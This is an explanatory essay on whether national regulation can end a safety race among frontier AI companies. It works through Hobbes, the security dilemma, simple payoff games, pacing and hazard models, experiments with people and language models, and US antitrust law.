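# Whether national regulation can resolve a race among AI companies that states cannot resolve among themselves

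## Why is a race among companies different from a race among states?

In an AI race, each company or state moves faster and takes more risk than it would if it could be sure the others would hold back. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two such races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. The companies are frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable models. In both races, the worry is that whoever stops to test a system properly, or to work out how to keep control of it, will fall behind someone who doesn't.

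A government can forbid both OpenAI and Anthropic to do something, check whether they comply, and punish them if they don't, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. If races happen because nobody can hold all the racers to the same limit, then the race among companies seems to have the solution that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed in 1651, a common authority with the power to enforce rules on everyone.

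### Hobbes on people and kings

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or by teaming up with others. Equal ability gives people equal hopes, and two people who want the same thing and can't share it become enemies. People then come to distrust each other, because anyone who plants a field has to expect that others will come to take it and perhaps kill the owner. Hobbes concludes that the reasonable response is "anticipation," which means attacking first and mastering others until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger.

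This holds even for people with no appetite for conquest. Because some people do enjoy conquest, Hobbes says, those who would happily live "within modest bounds" would not last long if they only defended themselves. He also lists gain and glory as causes of quarrel, but distrust matters most for races because it makes people dangerous who would rather not be. Hobbes counts a lasting readiness to fight as war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain for days rather than a single shower. While that readiness lasts, nobody farms, builds or sails, because nobody can count on keeping the results.

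The way out, for Hobbes, is for everyone to give up the right to do whatever they like, on condition that the others do the same, because a person who disarmed alone would only "expose himself to prey". Promises aren't enough, he writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". So people authorize one person or assembly, the sovereign, to use everyone's strength against anyone who breaks the peace.

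A sovereign punishes anyone who attacks, and everybody knows it. This does not make people nicer, and Hobbes reminds his readers that they lock their chests at night even with laws and armed officers about. But people struck first because they feared being attacked, and once that fear goes, they no longer have that reason to strike.

Hobbes thinks people in some places really did live without a common power over them, and he points to kings as another example. Kings stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. Yet he does not call for a king over the kings, because by staying armed they protect their subjects' industry, such as farming and trade, and so the misery of individuals without a government does not follow. This argument depends on the subjects being spared, so it would be much weaker for a contest over a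 technology that could hurt the subjects of every king at once.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the condition of Hobbes's kings anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them, so the word does not imply disorder. Kenneth Waltz did more than anyone to make the idea central to the field, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). On his account, some people within a state have the right to command and others have the duty to obey, but no such relationship exists between states, so each must look after itself. Waltz thought that this arrangement, rather than the character of leaders, leads states to arm. Even peaceable governments would do so, because each has to plan for the chance that another isn't peaceable.

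When groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so they gather power too, and nobody ever has enough. John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted it with life under a government, where a person can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain could not strengthen its navy so harmlessly, because the ships it needed to protect its trade routes could also raid any coast and cut off other countries' trade. Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defense is easier than attack and when states are hard to destroy, which is close to Hobbes's point about kings. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are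 always in the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. The closer Rosato is to being right, the more it matters whether companies are in a different position from states.

### A game for two companies

Two companies, A and B, can each race or be careful, which means testing thoroughly and holding a model back until it is safe. The numbers measure how well each company does.

| | B is careful | B races |
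|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Racing earns A one more point whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither company has to be greedy or stupid to end up in it, even if both understand the payoffs perfectly.

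British army planners reasoned this way in a 1903 memorandum, quoted by Jervis, about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain; if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off; if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money to stay where they were. The planners therefore favored building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

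If a government imposes a 2-point fine on any company that races, a lone racer gets 4 − 2 = 2, and two racers get 1 − 2 = −1 each. A then does better by being careful, whether B is careful (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both are careful, both get 3, and neither pays the fine.

Racing was worth one extra point, so any fine above 1 deters racing if a company that races is certain to be caught. If the chance of catching it is *p* and the fine is *F*, the company expects to lose *p* × *F*, which must be more than 1. A fine of 2 therefore works only if the government catches more than half of the companies that race. A government that catches one in four needs a fine above 4.

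These payoffs describe a harsher situation than the definition of a race at the start. Company A would race even if it knew for certain that B would be careful, because racing would earn it 4 instead of 3. If the lone racer's payoff were 2 instead of 4, care would be best against a careful rival (3 against 2), and racing would be best only against a rival that races (1 against 0). Jervis calls this kind of game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if everyone stays at his post and lose the stag if one man runs after a rabbit. Solid assurance that the others will be careful might be enough in a Stag Hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. The fine of 2 works in both games, which is a fair argument for it when nobody knows which game the companies are in.

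It also means that the racers themselves have a reason to want the fine. Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with Teddy Green, a Boston hockey player whose brain was injured by a stick. Other players still skated without helmets, some out of vanity or fear of ridicule, and many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he still played without one.

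A 2005 Taipei Times column about Schelling makes the stronger claim that hockey players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet almost always favor a rule requiring them when they vote in secret. These choices are consistent because a player deciding about his own helmet gains a point by going without one, whatever the others do, while a player voting on the rule is choosing between 1 point for everybody without it and 3 for everybody with it.

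Some people in the AI race now talk like the hockey players. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was blunter: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

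An executive can race as fast as possible and still sincerely ask for a rule against racing. But unlike a helmet rule, which affects every player equally, a rule about AI may burden some companies more than others. When Amodei's essay came out, Axios expected it to revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

### The argument and its four conditions

The case for national regulation can now go into numbered steps.

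1. Companies race because racing is each one's best choice as things stand, although all of them would do better if all were careful.
2. A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competitor at once, makes care the best choice if the penalty a company expects for breaking it is larger than what it gains by racing.
3. Companies, unlike states, live under a government that can make such a rule and enforce it.
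4. The government will use that power to end the race.
5. So national regulation can end the race among companies, even while the race among states goes on.

The steps about incentives are reasonably sound if the game resembles the real race. The steps about governments are much weaker because they make assumptions about actual governments that may be false. The argument requires four conditions, and the easiest way to find them is to change the game until the argument fails.

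To stop the race, the government has to reach every competitor that matters. Suppose the fine applies to A but not to B, because B is in another country. B races and gets 4. A stays careful and gets 0, since racing would leave it with −1. With no rule, A would have had 1, so the rule has left the one company that obeyed it worse off without stopping the race. Schelling's article gives a fairly exact way to define which competitors matter. In a game with many players, there is some smallest group whose members do better by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. In the two-company game, that group is both companies. Among whaling ships, there may be no such group, because if enough crews hunt without limit, no number of other crews will gain by holding back.

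The government must have the capacity to detect breaches and punish them. The expected penalty for a breach is *p* × *F*, the probability of being caught times the fine, so the rule fails if either is too low. Even a huge fine does not deter a breach that inspectors cannot detect.

The government must be independent of the companies it regulates. In the game, a company with influence over the government would prefer not a weak rule for everybody but a strong rule for its rival and an exemption for itself, which would raise its own payoff from 3 to 4.

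The government has to want the race to end. Suppose it fines racers 2 points but also gives them contracts and subsidies worth 2 points, perhaps because it is racing another government. These cancel the fine, and racing is again the best choice.

### What else a government can do to a company

Hobbes wrote about companies as well as kings, and he had worked for some. Sébastien Bauer's *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company* describes Hobbes's work for the Virginia Company and its Bermuda subsidiary, both of which had serious problems for him to sort out. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, Hobbes treats only commonwealths as independent. A corporation of merchants exists with the sovereign's permission and within limits the sovereign sets. If it commits a crime, the sovereign can fine it or dissolve it, and dissolution is the death penalty for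 such "artificial and fictitious bodies". A member with a grievance against the company takes it to the sovereign's judges, because the company is only a "fellow-subject" and cannot judge its own case.

Few of a government's powers over companies have a counterpart among states. A court can dissolve a company, and its staff will find other jobs, whereas dissolving a state against its will usually takes a war. A threat to dissolve a company is therefore easier to carry out and more credible, at least until the government comes to depend on the company's products.

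Courts can also restrain a company without dissolving it. Someone a company has injured can sue it, and the company has to appear and hand over documents, whereas a state normally appears before an international court only if it has agreed to. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can also partly substitute for fines. A company that expects to pay for the damage its haste causes has less to gain from racing, and no regulator has to spot the problem beforehand. But a company can pay only what it has, so the prospect of damages that would bankrupt it ten times over deters it no more than damages that would bankrupt it once.

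Jervis points to another difficulty for states: leaders who sincerely favor restraint cannot bind their successors. A statute binds a company's future chief executives as well as the present one, and it also binds companies founded later. Legislatures can repeal statutes, however, so some of the problem moves to the government. Companies also have less to fear from losing. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and a company that loses a race may go bankrupt but does not risk military occupation as a state does.

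States have one advantage over companies in stopping a race, because they may make whatever treaties they like with each other. Hobbes thought leagues between commonwealths were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted, but he was suspicious of leagues among subjects, who could turn to their sovereign and so had no honest need of leagues. Modern competition law reflects some of the same suspicion. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the AI industry, and also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Even if a government does nothing about the race, its antitrust law may hinder companies that want to stop it themselves.

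### Who has drawn the contrast for AI

In the section "Governance and Anarchy" of *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022, Allan Dafoe writes that under anarchy "everyone's final recourse is force" and that rivalry between great powers is the hardest conflict to govern. He also describes commercial races in which pressure for profit seems to have led companies to take excessive risks, with fatal results. His examples are Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX airliner and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars. The section contains most of the argument that governments can settle the race among companies but not the one among states, though Dafoe does not state that conclusion outright.

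Dafoe's examples show that having a government over the racers is not enough, since Boeing and Uber both had one and Boeing also had a specialized regulator. Dafoe lists what an institution needs to govern well. Its remit must cover the right territory and issues, which is close to reach. It needs technical and institutional competence and enough influence over material incentives, which together make up capacity. It must also legitimately represent the people affected, which overlaps with independence. The list omits will, perhaps because Dafoe was asking whether an institution could do the job, not whether it would want to.

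He also gives a reason to start at the national level. Any political solution to global anarchy risks putting too much power in one place and, at worst, creating a global tyranny. A national rule for companies doesn't need a new authority over states.

Ferguson separates the two races more sharply than Dafoe does, and has much less faith in the sovereign. He compares the leading AI companies to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, and thinks a regulator would have as little hold over them as the FBI had over organized crime in the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison proves less than he wants, because the Mafia always had a sovereign above it, and in 1986 federal prosecutors convicted the heads of several New York families. Until then, the government had lacked the capacity and will to do so. Ferguson's own account of AI also suggests a lack of will, since he says that Washington consciously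 decided not to regulate. He also mentions that every nuclear utility in the United States joined an industry safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so American companies in a dangerous business have accepted common oversight before.

Ferguson's remedy is harder to rebut. He would begin with the states, because he thinks an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce the companies' need to behave like mafia families. On this view, the race among companies is partly a product of the race among states, and a government that is still racing other states will not get far in stopping the companies.

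## Could the companies slow down without a government?

National regulation would be unnecessary if the companies could stop racing on their own. People do keep some promises that nobody enforces, although Hobbes thought such promises were only words. About five AI companies also ought to be easier to organize than the many ships of a whaling fleet.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described careful AI development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all did their part but each is tempted not to. They believed that many AI companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society. But customers can't tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward a safer one, and some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. Competition makes this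 worse, because a company that spends longer on testing may lose the advantage of being first. They granted that this advantage may be small in AI, giving companies less reason to race, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research.

They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in the two-company game, where two careful companies got 3 each, two racers got 1 each, and a lone racer got 4 while its careful rival got 0.

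- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (the 3 is high).
- Shared downside: both lose a lot if both race (the 1 is low).
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much (the 0 is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company that races alone doesn't gain much (the 4 is not too high).
- High trust: each company expects the other to be careful.

Trust alone can't help in that game, because racing earns a company one more point whatever its rival does. Trust can help if a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, as in the Stag Hunt. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q* then expects 3*q* from being careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing, so being careful is better whenever *q* is above one half. So companies that want to cooperate have to reduce the advantage of racing alone before trust can help.

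Askell and her coauthors suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, do some research together, open more of their work to oversight, and reward each other for meeting safety standards. These are sensible ways to build trust, but a table with one choice per company can't show whether they would be enough, because real companies choose their speed again every month and can react to each other.

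### A model with a shared disaster

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing, which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Twelve days later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled when two companies that care only about profit would pace without a government telling them to.

Each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, or rate of disasters, either stays the same or rises as that company gets further above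 the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever, even if only one of them crossed the threshold.

Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance equally. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, with time measured in years, a year of racing multiplies a company's profit by about 1.65, and a year of racing by its rival multiplies it by about 0.74. If both race for a year, each company's profit grows to about 1.22 times what it was.

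Now suppose that the companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), and there is never any danger. With a starting profit of 1 and a discount rate of *r*, each company's future profits are worth

P = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, because next year's profit is worth less to a company that may not be there to earn it. So racing is worth

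R = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when P ≥ R. This holds when the first denominator is no larger than the second, so that *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, or

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. With *g* = 0.5, the hazard threshold is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year.

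A hazard above 0.1 makes pacing possible but does not rule out racing. Suppose a company is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it is safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. That is more than the net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both companies slow down, because each then spares the other some harm. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here.

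The table gives an example from each of the three regions, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3.

| Hazard per year | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, each company does best by pacing if it expects the other to pace and by racing if it expects the other to race. The gain from racing against a racer can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader whose rival is determined to race gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. Two companies that started level and both paced would get 0.4 each. In the middle region, then, each company needs assurance that the other will pace, and the companies might be able to provide it without a government.

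The top row is more troubling. With a hazard of 0.05 per year, the chance of a disaster within ten years of racing is about 39%, yet both companies still prefer that both race. They have no collective action problem to solve. Unlike the hockey players, who would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot, the companies would vote against a rule that restrained them both. Their conflict is with everybody else, so trusting each other would not settle it.

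That result depends on companies counting a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about any of society's other losses would pace more readily. Askell and her coauthors treat pure profit-seeking as an implausible worst case. The people in these companies plainly do care. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing. It is harder to tell whether their employers' decisions reflect this concern.

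The model also assumes that both companies know the hazard, but real companies disagree about it, often widely. The company less worried about disaster then determines whether both race. If one company believes the hazard is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05, the second will race, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

If safety is already far behind the most capable AI systems, companies in the model lose too much by pausing until it catches up, so even those that would have paced from the threshold keep racing. Companies that hope to slow down on their own therefore have reason to do so early. Faster safety research also helps by lowering the hazard at which pacing becomes possible, from 0.1 to 0.05 if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But in the version where the hazard rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither company gains by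 changing its own) even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works in the middle region when each company can see what the other is doing. In practice, a company can see its rivals' released models but not the ones they are still building or using only internally.

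The model therefore includes a lag *L* between when a company develops a capability and when it releases the result. A company that cheats can race for the whole of *L* before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never win back because neither company can go faster than speed 1. The rival then races in retaliation, which still hurts the cheater, but this comes late, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

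In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is within a limit that depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.15, the formula gives a limit of about 1.8 years. The limit drops to about four months at a hazard of 0.11, which is barely high enough to make pacing better than racing. At 0.25 and above, pacing can survive any lag because the danger alone deters a company from cheating.

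Companies may therefore benefit from letting outsiders inspect their work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", such as the nonprofit METR, which would track a company's unreleased models and so shorten or remove the lag. This doesn't require a law. But every company that matters has to let the evaluator in, show it everything and allow it to report what it finds, and a company planning to cheat has the most reason to refuse.

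### Experiments with people and language models

In mathematical models of the race, companies follow their best strategy perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the companies instead. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the task, each playing against one other participant.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a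 setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

After the opening round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers had also expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their choices, but it did not.

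The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both played Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

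The experiment gives some reason to hope that companies will restrain themselves, because participants copied safe choices as well as risky ones and were more likely to switch to Safe after the other player had chosen it. Players also had less reason to be cautious than in Fudenberg and Koh's model in one respect, since a setback hurt only the winner and there was no shared disaster to fear. However, people playing for a few pounds are in a very different position from a board of directors.

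In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. For the models tested with six descriptions of the company's executive, switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

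It isn't clear that such models understand the race they are in. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. If researchers used language models to predict whether AI companies will cooperate, the results would mostly reflect the choice of model and prompt.

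### Why an agreement may be illegal

The obvious way for companies to assure each other that they will slow down is to make an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like one, because subscribers would pay the same price for a worse model than they would have gotten under competition.

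An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its motive were safety. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied, in effect, that an association cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

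In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To enable the talks, the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but it wouldn't have to take part. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that he welcomed a federal framework but that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. They may both be right, because competitors can often share safety techniques or write a technical standard together without breaking the law, but an agreement about how fast they develop AI carries much more legal risk.

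On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies made most of their illegal deal in public on September 12, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it the same day. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one.

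A clear weak point in the suit is that four executives praising the same idea may not amount to an agreement. American law lets each company slow down on its own, even if it expects the others to do the same. The case was still at an early stage on October 3, when *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) noted that the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone else. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage, so even a doubtful suit gives its lawyers a reason to keep it out of further talks with competitors about slowing down.

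The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. On this view, the companies may follow a common rule set by a government but can't legally write one for themselves.

Companies seem unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and, as Fortune reported, has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Regulators could publish guidance on the kinds of cooperation they intend to leave alone, but subscribers could still sue, because American antitrust law gives private parties that right and only Congress can take it away. So companies that want to bind each other to a slower pace need a government at least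 to permit it.

The companies could still pace themselves without any agreement, by watching and responding to each other, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in the model this depends heavily on seeing a rival's unreleased work, and antitrust lawyers worry when competitors share their plans. An independent evaluator that published only what rivals needed to know would carry less antitrust risk than direct exchanges, though perhaps still some.

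### Promises without penalties

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, set out some common commitments in writing. It provides for four layers of control over AI systems, but it has no penalties for a signatory that breaks it and sets no limit on speed.

The Accord does not change the payoffs in the two-company game. It sets no fine for racing and no limit on the rate of progress, so a signatory could double its rate without violating it. The Accord could still help if the companies are in the middle region, where each would pace if it expected the others to, because a public commitment may make them somewhat more confident in each other. It could also help if the controls are good, because safety would then advance faster, which lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile. Both effects depend on the signatories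 keeping their commitments, which the Accord gives them no new reason to do.

Amodei has long had a more hopeful account of how companies influence each other, which he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a safer practice and benefits, for example by attracting customers or recruits or improving its reputation. Its rivals then copy the practice so as not to look worse. This doesn't require the companies to agree to anything, so it carries less antitrust risk.

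At least once, fiercely competing AI companies have adopted roughly the same kind of safety policy without a law requiring it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. The British government deserves some credit, because it had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Still, all three policies came out within eight months, which would have been good progress for a regulator.

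However, slowing down might make a company fall behind in the race, whereas writing a safety policy doesn't. In the example above, a company that slows from speed 1 to 0.5 gives up 0.25 per year in the growth rate of its profits, and recovers some of that only if its rivals slow down too. If customers can't tell which model is safer, as Askell and her coauthors argued, they are unlikely to make up the difference. The strategy also gives a careful company a reason to keep racing, since rivals are more likely to copy a company at the frontier than one that has dropped behind.

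So a race to the top will probably spread evaluations, safety research and published policies, which make pacing easier, but do much less for pacing itself. Amodei doesn't seem to expect more from it, and by November 2026 he was setting out principles for legislation.

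## What must a rule do to stop the race?

Legislation could take many forms, from a limit on the computing power a company may use for research to a duty to pay for any damage, and some of these would not slow the race. In the two-company game, a fine of 2 points was enough to stop the race, but the game counted everything a company gains by racing together, while an actual rule may remove one reason to race and leave another.

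### Two reasons to go too fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) gives two reasons AI companies race. The first is that a company is more likely to win commercial leadership if it reaches the most powerful AI early. A head start improves one company's chances only by worsening the others', so if they all speed up equally, nobody's chances change. The second is that a company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. If a catastrophe at one of three companies would ruin all three, a company deciding whether to speed up counts its own loss and ignores the other two companies' losses.

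Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute (its chips, data centers and electricity) to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A company that slows down knows more about safety by the time it builds its most dangerous models, but it also spends more months running dangerous ones. In Gan's scenario, the first effect is larger.

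If the three companies in the model chose one speed together, their only loss from a month's delay would come from waiting for their profits, and Gan puts that loss at 0.25%. They would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.0025, or 0.25%.

A company that decides alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. And it counts only a third of the danger it removes, so the month has to remove three times as much, or 8.25%. That is 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together. For *N* companies, the formula is

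*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to win, and κ measures how much a head start matters. Here *r* is 0.25%, π is 0.5 and κ is 7.5%, so the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. With that κ, a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.

| Why companies hurry | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Compute in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
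|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| The contest alone | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| The unshared danger alone | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69 months. Putting 0.06% of compute into capability research is close to a pause, but compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so even that small share eventually becomes a large amount.

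The effects of the two reasons multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. This is fairly good news for regulators, because a rule that fully removed either reason would cut the risk by more than half.

The common rule in the table is the one that suits the three companies best. It doesn't account for harm to everyone else, which is a reason to go even slower, or for what customers lose by waiting for better models, which is a reason to go faster.

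### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The proposals offered these figures "for the sake of example". Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research. The model therefore estimates how much difference a common rule would make in a race like this, not how long a race will take or how likely a catastrophe is.

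A common rule helps less if racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 11.8%, the model can't be fitted, because no value of κ makes companies choose to put half of their compute into research. They would put in more than half even with no prize, since speed brings profits sooner and adds little danger. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, but if the danger is that low even in such a race, Gan's account of what drives it is unreliable. The model also can't be fitted if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

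In the model, slowing down makes sense only if safety research works. If nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, a month of delay would only add a month of exposure, and companies would not slow down even if they decided together.

In Gan's model, companies also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they can't retaliate against a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can retaliate, and this sometimes keeps them pacing without a law. Gan's model therefore probably understates the prospects for voluntary restraint.

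### Half measures

Requiring more safety work without regulating speed, which some politicians might prefer, leaves a high risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. When every company must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies also raise capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%. The increase in capability research is extreme, since it leaves no compute for customers, whose payments the model doesn't count. Real companies need revenue, so they would probably offset less of the gain from safety spending.

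A single company that slows down on its own also helps less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what the common rule achieves. It would still be remarkable for one company to bring about, but the company would give up much of its chance at the prize.

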